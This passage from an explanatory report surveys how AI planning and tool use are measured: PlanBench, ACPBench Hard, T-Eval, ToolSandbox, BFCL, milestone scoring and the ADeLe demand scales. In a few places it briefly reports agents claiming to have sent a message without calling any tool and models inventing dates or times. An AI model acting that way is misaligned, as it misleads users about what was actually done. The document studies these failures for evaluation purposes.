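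### How well models do

GPT-4 did poorly in the first tests, solving 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems and finding the optimal plan for 33%. It checked 58.6% of plans correctly and replanned successfully 48.1% of the time. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a sequence of actions and asked for the resulting state, it was right 31.8% of the time, so it was no better at predicting a plan's outcome than at writing a plan.

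Newer models have nearly solved plan generation at this level of difficulty. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on four of PlanBench's problem sets without extra software, and the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. PDDL is the standard language for describing planning problems.

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduced 360 much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them and GPT-5 solved 205, while GPT-3.5 had solved none. The best conventional planner, which had 30 minutes per problem on modest hardware, solved 234. Stronger language models have come out since, so these figures probably understate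 what current systems can do.

Even within plan generation, performance varies with the domain and the names used. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making and serving sandwiches, but only 16 of 45 about directing planetary rovers. LAMA, a conventional planner, solved 34 of the rover problems. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini solved 231 problems instead of 245, and GPT-5 solved 152 instead of 205. The change doesn't affect a conventional planner, so part of what looks like planning in these models depends on familiar words.

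Corrêa's team accepted any valid plan. On Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the towers from there. In the four-block problem, that strategy produces the same wasteful six-step plan that GPT-4 gave. The team says conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

The strongest models have been tested less thoroughly on the finer sub-tasks. The table below gives the percentage of ACPBench Hard questions that four models answered correctly. OpenAI's two o1 models date from 2024 and are included for historical comparison. GPT OSS 120B is a 2025 OpenAI model that anyone can download, and Qwen3.5-27B is a newer, smaller model. The Qwen figures come from *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which the model reasoned step by step before answering.

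| Sub-task | o1-mini | o1-preview | GPT OSS 120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 70 | 89 | 79 | 76 |
| Next action | 64 | 80 | 78 | – |
| Plan checking | 78 | 26 | 70 | 93 |
| Reachability | 60 | 66 | 68 | 57 |
| Landmarks | 38 | 56 | 49 | 54 |
| Justification | 44 | 46 | 5 | – |
| Applicability | 38 | 44 | 0 | 39 |
| Action reachability | 6 | 12 | 13 | 7 |

The low scores for applicability are surprising, because knowing which actions are allowed seems like the most basic part of planning. The older GPT-4o scored 97% when asked whether one particular action was allowed, but 25% when asked to list all the allowed actions. Much of that drop could come from the scoring, which requires the whole list to be right. With four blocks there are 32 possible actions: four ways to pick up, four to put down, 12 to stack and 12 to unstack. A model that judged each one correctly 97%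 of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only 38% of the time (0.97³²). When Kokel and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping lists, o1-preview's score rose from 44% to 57%.

The team capped answers at 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models. These limits are short for a model that reasons at length and may also have lowered some scores. A correct answer can be weak evidence of skill. For example, o1-preview got 16 action-reachability questions right, but nine of those answers were "None" and four were that a block cannot be stacked on itself.

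The sub-tasks have some connection to planning as a whole. Kokel and colleagues trained a small model on the original seven ACPBench abilities, then tested it on PlanBench's plan-generation problems. Its score rose from 24 to 44 on Blocksworld but only from 14 to 15 on Logistics, which is about delivering packages by truck and plane. The training had covered both kinds of problem, so unfamiliarity with Logistics does not explain the difference.

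### Other ways to divide planning

The Fudan taxonomy divides planning and decision-making into 14 sub-skills, few of which come up in Blocksworld. As Fang and colleagues define them, six come before any choice: framing the problem, judging one's own competence, finding information, appraising it, combining it into a recommendation, and adapting that recommendation to local constraints. The next two are generating options and comparing them. The remaining six are sequencing the actions, anticipating obstacles, winning over the people affected, carrying out the plan, monitoring the results, and revising the plan when something goes wrong.

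This list fits tasks like choosing a supplier better than tasks like stacking blocks. PlanBench and ACPBench state the goal, the facts and the permitted actions, so a model doesn't have to frame the problem or look anything up. They do test sequencing and, through replanning, revision. The 14 sub-skills, in turn, don't include knowing whether an action is allowed or predicting exactly what it will change. A model could therefore do well on the 14 sub-skills and badly on these benchmarks, or the reverse.

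The difference affects what counts as research on planning. In the Fudan team's planning papers, the most common sub-skills are comparing and selecting options (93.0%), generating options (77.8%) and framing the problem (76.1%). The first, by definition, requires a model to compare alternatives against explicit criteria and justify its choice. A test of choosing between two job offers would qualify, even if the model never had to put two actions in order.

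Burnell and colleagues treat planning as a single executive function, without dividing it further. This is enough to compare a system's planning with a person's, but it does not distinguish a model that wastes two steps on the red block from one that tries to pick up the orange block while already holding another.

Surveys of AI agents often divide planning by how engineers build it into a system. Typical categories are breaking a task into parts, choosing among several plans, calling an external planner, reflecting on past attempts and using memory. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers moved from external planners to prompts that draw out step-by-step reasoning, and then to models such as o1 that learned to plan during training. It treats memory as a capability separate from planning.

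These headings name methods, and the same method can require different abilities in different systems. An agent that calls an external planner doesn't need to search for a plan itself, but it must describe the problem correctly. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, GPT-5-mini's PlanBench average rose from 76.6% to 91.6% when the researchers placed it inside a system of agents that work with PDDL. The higher score measures the whole system, so it doesn't show that the model became better at finding plans.

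Conventional planning software is divided by function instead. Graef and Georgievski examined 20 planning systems and identified 18 functions, including separate ones for solving a problem, validating a plan, monitoring its execution and reacting to unexpected events. Benchmark makers disagree about whether the last of these, replanning, is part of planning. But this software standardly separates solving from validating, which raises the question of whether language models do too.

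### Can a model check plans but not produce them?

Checking a plan is likely to be easier than producing one, because a system can check a plan by going through the steps once and testing each precondition. To produce a plan, it may have to explore an enormous number of possible sequences. Finding a plan is PSPACE-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every problem, while the time needed to check one grows only in proportion to the length of the plan and the number of facts.

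GPT-4 scored 58.6% at checking plans and 34.3% at generating them on PlanBench. This gap does not show that checking and generating are separate skills, because a single planning ability would produce it if checking were easier. A crossover, in which one model generates plans better than another but checks them worse, would be better evidence, because a difference in difficulty alone cannot reverse the ranking of two models.

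On ACPBench Hard, the ranking of o1-preview and o1-mini appears to reverse between two sub-skills. o1-preview scored 80% to o1-mini's 64% at choosing the next action, the benchmark's closest equivalent to producing a plan, but 26% to o1-mini's 78% at checking plans. Taken at face value, these scores mean that o1-preview could work towards a goal but could not spot a faulty plan.

o1-preview seems to have found roughly the right place in the plan and then miscounted. In 86% of the cases it got wrong, its answer was one step too early or too late, and counting those near misses as correct would have raised its score to about 90%. In the original ACPBench, where the two models checked plans without having to give a step number, o1-preview scored higher, by 90% to 82% on yes-or-no questions and by 63% to 56% on multiple choice. The crossover therefore has more to do with numbering steps than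 with checking plans. Kokel and colleagues also found that most smaller models answered 1, 10 or 100 to most of the step-number questions, which suggests guessing.

Huang and colleagues looked for separate abilities more systematically. They ran 11 downloadable models on ACPBench Hard, in up to three set-ups each, and fitted several statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. One assumed a single planning ability. Others assumed two or more, with strength in one either able or unable to make up for weakness in another. The version that gave the best balance of fit and simplicity had two abilities that could not replace each other:

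P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's levels on the two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the levels the question requires, and σ converts the difference between the two levels for each ability into a probability. Because the formula multiplies these probabilities, a model with a 95% chance on one part and a 20% chance on the other succeeds only 19% of the time.

Progression, applicability and plan checking depended mainly on what Huang's team calls operational reasoning, or following what individual actions do. Reachability, action reachability and landmarks depended mainly on structural enumeration, or surveying everything that could happen. Larger models and models that reasoned at greater length were better at operational reasoning but hardly any better at structural enumeration. The statistical evidence for two abilities rather than one is fairly modest. The two-ability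 version correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers held back from the fitting, compared with 84.7% for the single-ability version.

The team's experiments give the distinction more support, because Qwen3.5-27B could use a list of what could be reached but often could not make one. A complete and correct list raised its reachability score from 57% to 70%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a doctored list that supported the wrong answer lowered the score sharply. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, it scored only 35%, mostly because it described the problem incorrectly or its program searched wrongly. The correct list did not help with landmarks, where the score went from 54% to 52%, so the second ability may not be a single skill either.

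Huang and colleagues also found that models scored much higher when they only had to judge a suggested answer than when they had to find one themselves. For action reachability, average accuracy was 63% on yes-or-no questions and 3% on open-ended ones. But guessing gives 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the models were not very good at recognising answers either.

Models may sometimes score low at checking because they fail to use information they already have. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether a suggested answer was correct. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own stated judgements. On progression the probe reached 88%, and in 45% of cases it was right when the model's answer was wrong.

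Huang's team found a division between following individual steps and surveying the possibilities, which differs from the division between producing and checking plans. Checking a plan falls on the side of following steps, where the models were stronger. ACPBench Hard has no task that requires writing a whole plan, and choosing the next action drew on both following steps and surveying possibilities. To find out whether producing and checking are separate skills in the strongest current models, researchers would need to have the same models write and check plans for the same problems, with answer formats that do not cause counting mistakes to be scored as planning failures.

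## Which sub-skills make up tool use?

A Blocksworld problem lists every permitted action and exactly what each one changes. A software tool is a function outside the model, such as a contact search or a payment service, and the model has only a short description of what it does and which arguments (inputs) it takes. To use the tool, the model writes a call, a piece of structured text that names the tool and gives a value for each argument, and the harness runs it. Researchers also refer to this as "function calling".

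### One text message

Suppose someone tells a phone assistant, "Text Maya that I'm running 20 minutes late." The phone's mobile service is off, and the contact list has two Mayas. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scenario to test agents on a simulated phone. The agent can go wrong in at least eight places.

| Stage | What a good agent does | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
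| Decide whether to use a tool | Recognises that it cannot send a text without one | Replies "Done, I've told Maya" without calling anything |
| Find the right tool | Picks the contact search, then the messaging tool | Picks the email tool |
| Fill in the arguments | Gives Maya's phone number and the message | Puts "Maya" in the phone number field |
| Write a well-formed call | Follows the format that the harness expects | Leaves out a closing bracket, so nothing runs |
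| Read the result | Finds two Mayas and asks which one the user means | Texts the first one on the list |
| Chain the calls | Waits for the number before sending | Issues the search and the message together, so the message has no number to use |
| Recover from an error | Turns on mobile service and tries again | Repeats the same failing call |
| Stop | Confirms that the message went out and finishes | Sends it again to make sure |

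An evaluator can test the first four stages with a single call, but the other four require a tool that responds. Tool use is narrower in DeepMind's taxonomy, which places it under generating actions and leaves the choice of action to other faculties. Only writing the call and perhaps filling in its arguments would count as tool use there.

### Scoring each step separately

*T-Eval* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) divides tool use into six sub-tasks. Language models wrote requests that needed some of 15 tools, and GPT-3.5 worked out a solution to each request step by step. People checked the results and kept 553 of about 1,500, which the team split into 23,305 test cases. In several sub-tasks, the model being tested receives the request and the reference solution up to some point and supplies only the next piece, so its own earlier mistakes can't affect later steps.

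The table gives GPT-4's original scores beside those of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a much smaller model that *ToLeaP* (2025) tested later. Both sets of scores are for plain-text answers, the easier of T-Eval's two formats.

| Sub-task | What the model supplies | Scoring | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The whole sequence of calls, in advance | Longest sequence that matches the reference in order | 88.9 | 65.1 |
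| Reason | The next thought | Similarity to the reference thought | 65.6 | 62.3 |
| Retrieve | The next tool | Match with the reference tool | 91.3 | 96.7 |
| Understand | The arguments for the next call | Similarity to the reference arguments | 83.2 | 63.4 |
| Instruct | A call in the required format, given the tool and arguments | Accuracy of the tool name and values | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Review | A verdict on a tool's response | Multiple choice with five options | 94.5 | 70.0 |

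The small model does slightly better than GPT-4 at picking the tool and writing the call, but much worse at planning, filling in arguments and judging whether a response is useful. Its plain-text scores also don't show how much it struggles when it has to answer in JSON, the structured format that most software uses. It scores 99.1 when it is given the content and only has to format it as JSON, but 62.3 when it also has to choose the tool and 51.3 when it also has to work out the arguments.

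The low "reason" scores are harder to interpret. A sensible next thought can take many forms, but each answer is compared with a single reference thought, which may be why GPT-4 scored only 65.6. Models may also score higher for resembling GPT-3.5, which worked out the reference solutions. GPT-3.5 outscored GPT-4 at picking tools in plain text by 98.3 to 91.3, though the two were almost level in JSON.

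*ToolEyes* (2024), from the month after T-Eval, used five abilities: format alignment, intent comprehension, behaviour planning, tool selection and answer organisation. T-Eval's six sub-tasks do not include answer organisation, which means turning the results into a useful reply, and ToolEyes does not list reviewing a tool's response as a separate ability. Neither list includes deciding whether to use a tool.

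### Whether to call anything

*WTU-EVAL* (Ning, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models decide whether to use a tool, using 11 datasets. Six contained problems for which a calculator, translator or search tool would help, and five contained questions that a model could answer unaided. Each model attempted the questions with and without access to tools. In one example, a passage gave the new weight of a hamburger, but ChatGPT called a calculator, entered the wrong figures and got the answer wrong.

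In WTU-Eval, ChatGPT's accuracy on one set of yes-or-no reading questions fell from 89% without tools to 6% with them. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised it to 76%. The examples also showed the model how to lay out its answer, so much of the drop may have come from the complicated format the prompt required. The comparison therefore does not separate poor judgement about tools from trouble following instructions. All the models tested date from 2023 or earlier.

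Later tests more directly score the decision whether to call a tool. The best known is in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which describes the leaderboard as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. In one category, none of the tools offered suits the request, so the correct response is to call none. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) gives a typical mistake: a small model responded to "Find out about traffic laws in Texas" by calling a tool that searches for lawsuits. Three small models made needless calls on 6, 11 and 17 of the 240 items, so even the worst was right on about 93% of them.

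ToolSandbox makes the decision whether to call a tool harder by removing one necessary tool and leaving closely related ones. In one scenario, the agent must work out a length of time but cannot look up the current date. GPT-4 invented a date and used it. Among the 2024 models, GPT-4o had the best average score on ToolSandbox (73.0) but scored only 42.0 on these impossible requests. Mistral-7B averaged only 29.8 but scored 76.8 on them because it often failed to call any tools. Lu and colleagues point out that this high score is a side effect of the model's poor performance on the rest of the test.

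A test of whether a model can refrain from using tools also needs matching items that require them. In *PluginEval* (2026), the model must call every necessary tool with the right arguments on some requests, and avoid a particular tool or all tools on others. The benchmark reports missed tools, wrong arguments and needless calls separately, so a model cannot do well by always calling tools or never calling them.

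*Skill-Use* (2026) makes a similar three-way division for "skills", which are packaged files of instructions that an agent can open when a job calls for them. Its 177 tasks score whether the agent opens the right file, follows the instructions, and leaves the file alone when it isn't relevant. Following the instructions earns credit only if the agent opened the file first. *Skill-Use* tested eight leading models in two harnesses and concluded in August 2026 that reliable skill use was still out of reach. Deciding when to act is therefore still worth testing, at least when the irrelevant options are plausible.

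### The tool, the arguments and the format

BFCL checks single-turn calls, which answer one message from the user, without running them. According to *Switchcraft* (2026), the checker breaks each call down into an abstract syntax tree, which contains the function name and the names, types and values of its arguments. It then compares these with a reference call. This lets it ignore differences that don't matter, such as the order of the arguments.

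The basic categories vary the number of tools offered and the number of calls required. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) reports the following percentages for BFCL's curated items. All four models used their native mode, the special call format their developers had trained them to produce. Qwen-3 4B has about four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

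| Tools offered | Calls required | Qwen-3 4B | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 75.3 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 66.4 |
| Several | One | 96.5 | 95.5 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
| One | Several | 92.0 | 94.5 | 89.0 | 69.0 |
| Several | Several | 90.5 | 92.0 | 77.5 | 40.0 |

These categories no longer separate strong models from weak ones. In every row, the small model is within three points of Claude and ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The remaining differences in scores are mostly due to factors other than general ability. When Taheri and colleagues described the tools to Qwen-3 4B in ordinary instructions instead of its native format, its score in the first row rose from 75.3% to 96.0%. That change had a larger effect than replacing the small model with any of the large ones.

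The categories can still show what is wrong with a particular small model. In the study with the Texas example, the researchers also broke down errors on items that need several tools and several calls. A model trained on the ToolAce dataset made the wrong number of calls on 36% of these items, usually too few, compared with 5.5% and 10% for the other two models. This weakness barely shows in an average over all the categories. None of the three models wrote unreadable calls on more than 2% of the items, and even small models now rarely have trouble producing a well-formed call.

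Filling in a tool's arguments remains harder, particularly when the user's wording isn't what the tool needs. ToolSandbox tests this in a category that includes turning "this Friday" into a calendar date and "Golden Gate Bridge" into a latitude and longitude. The 2024 models often invented the current time or miscalculated relative dates. They also chose the first of several matching places without asking the user. No published scores for large current models isolate this skill as cleanly as the single-turn categories isolate format, so it is hard to say how much of the weakness remains.

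### After the first result

A benchmark has to run the calls to test more than the calls themselves. BFCL does this for its multi-turn items, some of which leave out a necessary function or argument or bury the relevant information in a long context. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replayed each agent's calls one at a time on 200 of these items and 200 ToolSandbox scenarios. A program checked whether each call could run, given the tools available, the information the agent had obtained and the state of the system. This is much like checking an action's preconditions in Blocksworld. The method gives credit for any workable sequence of calls and records the first call that fails.

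The team ran GPT-5.4 in several set-ups, and the rows below give the results for the BFCL items. The plain agent reasons and acts one step at a time. In the second row, the model first writes a plan that guides its actions. In the third, a second model call checks that plan before the agent starts.

| Set-up | Runs with no invalid call | Recovered after an invalid call | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
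| Plain agent | 69% | 0 of 61 runs | 61% |
| Follows an unchecked plan | 47% | 88% of 106 runs | 94% |
| Follows a checked plan | 94% | 0 of 12 runs | 94% |

The two planning agents complete the same share of tasks, but in very different ways. More than half of the runs with an unchecked plan include a call that cannot work, though the agent usually recovers. Such errors may be acceptable when the agent is looking up a contact, but they are riskier when each call moves money or sends a message.

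The same model's recovery rate ranges from zero to 88% across set-ups, possibly because it makes different mistakes in each. An agent that follows an unchecked plan might try to delete a contact without its identifier, receive an error, look up the identifier and succeed. An agent that rarely makes such slips is left with harder failures to recover from. Recovery rates are therefore difficult to compare between agents unless they face the same errors. Rezaeian and colleagues mention other tests that address this by injecting faults into the tools.

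Their results on τ³-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules, show that invalid calls can account for few of an agent's failures. With GPT-5.4, the plain agent made no invalid call in 95% of its runs, but none of the four set-ups completed more than 51% of the airline and retail tasks. So in at least 44% of the plain agent's runs, every call was valid and the task still failed. In those runs, the agent must have made valid calls that were wrong for the customer, stopped before making all the necessary ones, or told the customer something incorrect.

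Some scenarios in ToolSandbox's original tests required the agent to chain calls by changing a setting before another tool would work, as with Maya's message. Surprisingly, the smaller models did better on these. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 83 and 85, while the larger GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored 69 and 75. The larger models tended to issue several calls at once, which saves time when the calls are independent but lost them points when one call depended on another.

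None of these benchmarks gives stopping a score of its own. In ToolSandbox, the simulated user ends the conversation, and the benchmark reports the number of turns separately from the main score. T-Eval's review sub-task tests whether an agent can judge that a response has met its goal, but not whether it then stops. The impossible requests test whether an agent gives up when it should, which is only part of knowing when to stop. An agent that texted Maya twice would probably still pass a check that her message is in the outbox, unless the test also forbade duplicates.

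### Matching the reference or checking the outcome

Step-by-step scoring shows where an agent went wrong, but it usually requires a reference answer, and a task often has more than one right answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to invite Ana, Ben and Chloe to a meeting. The order of the names doesn't matter, but BFCL's checker compares lists element by element. According to *Switchcraft*, it therefore rejects a call that lists them in a different order from the reference. The study's own checker also accepts a call that omits an optional argument when the tool's default matches the reference value.

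Free text is also hard to score, since "I'm running 20 minutes late" and "I'll be 20 minutes late" are equally good messages. *CONFETTI* (2025) uses a language model to score how closely such text agrees with the reference, instead of requiring an exact match. This accepts more valid answers but makes the score depend on another model's judgement.

Whole sequences of calls have the same difficulty. The assistant can look up Maya's number before or after it turns on mobile service, and a single reference sequence would mark one of these orders wrong. Lu and colleagues avoid this by writing "milestones", which are events that must happen, and fixing their order only where it matters. Their message-sending scenario has four:

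1. Mobile service is on.
2. The agent has searched for the right contact. This can happen before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent has called the messaging tool with the right arguments, after both of the above.
4. The outbox contains a message with exactly the right number and roughly the right text.

There can also be "minefields", events that must not happen, such as calculating with an invented date. The score for a run is

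score = M₊ × I(M₋ = 0)

Here M₊ is the average match between the run and the milestones, from 0 to 1, and M₋ is the match with the minefields. I equals 1 if the agent avoided every minefield and 0 otherwise, so one forbidden event reduces the score to 0. An agent that finds Maya and turns on mobile service but never sends the message would score about 0.5. The partial score helps with diagnosis, but people have to write the milestones for every scenario, which the team found took expert knowledge and many revisions. Two experts wrote all 1,032 scenarios.

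The simpler alternative is to check only the final state, for instance by comparing the shop's database with what it should contain. Any valid route then passes, including ones that the test's designers never considered. However, a failed result doesn't show what went wrong. If Maya gets no message, the final state is the same whether the agent picked the wrong tool, invented a number or gave up after the connection error. *MAVEN* (2026) similarly criticises τ²-Bench, the predecessor of τ³-bench, because its complex interactions make it unclear what caused a failure.

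Checking the outcome does not guarantee a correct verdict either. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared official verdicts with those of human experts on 496 tasks and found disagreements on 92, or 18.5%. In τ²-Bench's retail section, 11 of 112 verdicts were wrong. In one of these tasks, the agent took all the right actions and left the database in the right state, but failed because its reply did not contain the text "1628". In another, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent received a pass even though it handed the conversation to a human without processing either return.

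The audit found higher error rates in the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (13.5%), BFCL version 4 (20.0%) and LiveMCPBench (30.5%). It also concluded that replacing fixed checks with a language model as judge does not by itself make the marking reliable. If BFCL version 3 has a similar error rate, a gap of two or three points between models in its single-turn categories is very weak evidence that one is better at using tools.

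### Classifying tools is a different job

A list of sub-skills describes what an agent can do with tools, so it serves a different purpose from a list of the tools themselves. A company deciding whether to let an agent use its payment system needs to know what the system allows, however well the agent fills in arguments.

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on classifying agent tools, with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which came out that August, lists seven approaches that the participants proposed:

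- **Function:** what the tool enables the agent to do.
- **Access:** whether the tool can reach outside resources or change anything.
- **Risk:** how severe the possible harm is, and whether anyone can undo it.
- **Reliability:** whether the tool works consistently, and whether a given model uses it consistently.
- **Modality:** whether the agent operates it through text, robot commands or something else.
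- **Monitoring:** how easily people can observe its effects.
- **Autonomy:** how far the agent can use it without a person stepping in.

The participants did not settle on a single classification. Some suggested combining several, since a classification by risk, for instance, depends on where and how a company deploys the agent. NIST worked out two examples. The first sorts tools by function into perception (such as internet search), reasoning (such as calculators and memory) and action (such as running code or making phone calls). The second sorts them by both their permissions and their surroundings, so it separates a coding agent with full write access to a trusted set of files from a research agent that can only read the open internet.

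On the phone, the contact search is read-only and the messaging tool is not. Choosing the wrong Maya is therefore more serious at the second step than at the first, although the agent needs the same skill to avoid it. A risk assessment would need both kinds of list, one for how likely the mistake is and the other for how much harm it could do.

The two kinds of list are easy to confuse because they share some vocabulary. NIST's "planning" category contains programs that find paths or break jobs into parts. An agent with access to such a program may still be poor at the planning sub-skills that PlanBench tests, or at recognising when to call the program.

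## How is a test question matched to the sub-skills it needs?

The comparison between Agents A and B, the two imaginary office assistants, worked because someone had labelled every request in advance with the sub-skills it needed. Real benchmarks seldom have these labels, so evaluators have to decide which sub-skills each question needs. They can record this as a yes or no for each sub-skill, or as the amount of each sub-skill needed.

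### A tick or a number

Educational testers use a table called a Q-matrix to record which sub-skills each test item needs. Each row is an item, each column is a sub-skill, and a cell holds 1 if the item needs that sub-skill and 0 if it doesn't. With one column for choosing among similar tools and another for following a changed plan, the four kinds of office request become the rows 0 0, 1 0, 0 1 and 1 1. An item that needs several sub-skills has several 1s in its row.

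Tolan's team labelled work tasks with yes-or-no tags in 2021, and such tags remain common. *ARISE* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of an agent's training tasks one or more type tags, then uses the tags to help choose what the agent should practise next.

A tick does not show how much of a skill a question needs. The table below uses six example questions from a rubric for quantitative reasoning.

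| Question | Q-matrix | Demand level |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Japan? | 0 | 0 |
| Who has more apples, someone with 7 or someone with 5? | 1 | 1 |
| What does a $50 shirt cost at 20% off? | 1 | 2 |
| If 100 bacteria double every half hour, when will there be 10,000? | 1 | 3 |
| What is the volume of the solid made by rotating the area between two curves? | 1 | 4 |
| How could a simulation predict stock market trends? | 1 | 5+ |

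A model that solves the first four items and fails the last two has a clear limit. Graded levels reveal that limit, whereas the Q-matrix column would show only that the model passed three of the five items that need quantitative reasoning. Graded levels are also harder to annotate, because annotators must agree on where one level ends and the next begins.

### The ADeLe scales

The rubric in that table belongs to ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They published a revised version in *Nature* under the same title in April 2026. ADeLe contains 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks, including law school admission questions, competition mathematics, chemistry and puzzles about dates. Every item has a level on each of 18 scales.

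| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | Attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; formal sciences such as mathematics; applied sciences and professions; everyday knowledge |
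| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality (how unfamiliar the item is); volume (how long it takes) |

A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will fail.

Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to 5+, which covers level 5 and above. The rubric for each scale defines the ability in general, describes every level, and gives three examples of each level. On the scale for modelling other minds, level 2 includes working out from a wrinkled nose that someone dislikes a smell. Level 4 includes predicting that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it.

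The same level means different things on different scales, so level 4 on formal sciences and level 4 on volume are both high but not otherwise comparable. The knowledge levels follow formal education in most subjects, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5+. On the volume scale, each level from 2 upwards covers ten times as much working time as the one below it.

GPT-4o labelled the items. Each prompt contained one rubric, one item and an instruction to reason step by step before ending with a whole number from 0 to 5. With 18 scales and 16,108 items, this produced 289,944 labels.

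### One geometry problem

Someone cuts a convex polygon with 2,019 corners along straight lines, one from each corner to the corner three places further round. What is the smallest number of pieces that could result?

This problem appears as an example in two of the rubrics, at level 5+ for logical reasoning and level 1 for spatial and physical reasoning. The spatial level is low, even though the question is about cutting up a shape, because annotators using that rubric must consider the least spatial thinking someone could use to solve the item. The polygon doesn't move, and a solver can reason about which cuts cross without picturing all 2,019 of them.

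The other levels below come from applying the wording of the rubrics to the problem, and GPT-4o's own labels might differ.

| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 5+ | An example in the rubric |
| Spatial and physical reasoning | 1 | An example in the rubric |
| Formal sciences | 3 | Needs the properties of basic shapes, which the rubric places in high school |
| Applied sciences | 0 | The rubric lists another pure geometry problem at this level |
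| Modelling other minds | 0 | Nobody else's thoughts matter |
| Verbal expression | 1 | The answer is a single number |
| Atypicality | 2 | The rubric lists another competition problem at this level |
| Unguessability | 100% | The solver has no options to choose from |

Quantitative reasoning is harder to rate. The answer is a count, and simple counting is level 1, but reaching this count takes considerable mathematical insight, which the rubric reserves for the highest levels. Two careful raters could disagree by a level or more. If they settle on a high level, the question will also be less useful for measuring logic, because a model that fails it may be weak at either kind of reasoning.

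### Length, familiarity and guessing

The extraneous scales cover features of an item's design that can change how often models get it right without changing the skill it is meant to test. Suppose a benchmark puts ten simple additions in one item and requires all ten answers to be right. A model will fail this item more often than it fails any single sum because small chances of error add up, as they do in ACPBench Hard's lists of allowed actions. The quantitative level should stay the same, since each sum is as easy as before, and the volume scale records the extra length.

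Volume measures how long a fully competent person would take to read and finish the item. Level 1 covers one second to one minute, level 2 up to 10 minutes, level 3 up to 100 minutes, level 4 up to 1,000 minutes and level 5+ anything longer. The levels are so wide that OpenAI's two bands of delegated research work, two to four hours and four to eight hours, both fall within level 4, although its agents did worse on the longer assignments.

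A model may know the answer to a well-known riddle because the riddle and its solution appear all over the internet, which can make the model look better than it is. The atypicality scale starts at 0 for questions like "What is 2 + 2?" and rises as an item becomes less likely to have appeared before in the same form. Wording also affects the level. One level 4 example is a question about which part of the brain is active when people learn new words, rewritten in dense technical language.

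Guessing has its own measure because the number of options changes the odds of guessing correctly without changing the problem. A four-option question scores 75%, since a random guess fails three times in four, and a yes-or-no question scores 50%. The instructions given to GPT-4o also cover questions that have a limited set of answers but don't list them, such as "What day of the week does the event start?", which has seven possible answers.

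Scoring a question's length separately from the reasoning it requires can change how people interpret a result. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models did well on small puzzles, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, but collapsed when the puzzles grew. Many readers took this as evidence that the models could not reason. Zhou and colleagues scored the puzzles with the ADeLe rubrics and found that the reasoning levels stayed roughly between 2 and 4, while volume and atypicality varied widely. They concluded that the extra length was the main cause of the collapse.

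The labels show only that the larger puzzles mostly add steps rather than harder deductions. Whether those steps are "extraneous" depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone testing whether a model understands the rules can treat the need for 500 correct moves in a row as a nuisance, but an agent needs that ability to carry out a long job.

### How closely do the raters agree?

Labels are useful only if different annotators would give roughly the same ones. Five people independently applied the ADeLe rubrics to a sample of 50 items for each scale. They then agreed on shared labels using the Delphi method, in which raters see one another's judgements and revise their own over several rounds. This produced 900 human consensus labels to compare with GPT-4o's 289,944.

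The five people's original ratings averaged 0.83 on an index called r_WG, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86. Researchers generally regard 0.7 as good agreement. In its usual form, the index compares how much the ratings of an item vary with how much they would vary if the raters chose levels at random:

r_WG = 1 − *s*² / σ²

Here *s*² is the variance of the actual ratings, and σ² is the variance of random ratings, which is 35/12, or about 2.92, for six equally likely levels. If five people rate an item 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, the variance is 0.3 and the index is about 0.90. If they rate it 2, 3, 4, 3 and 5, the variance is 1.3 and the index is about 0.55.

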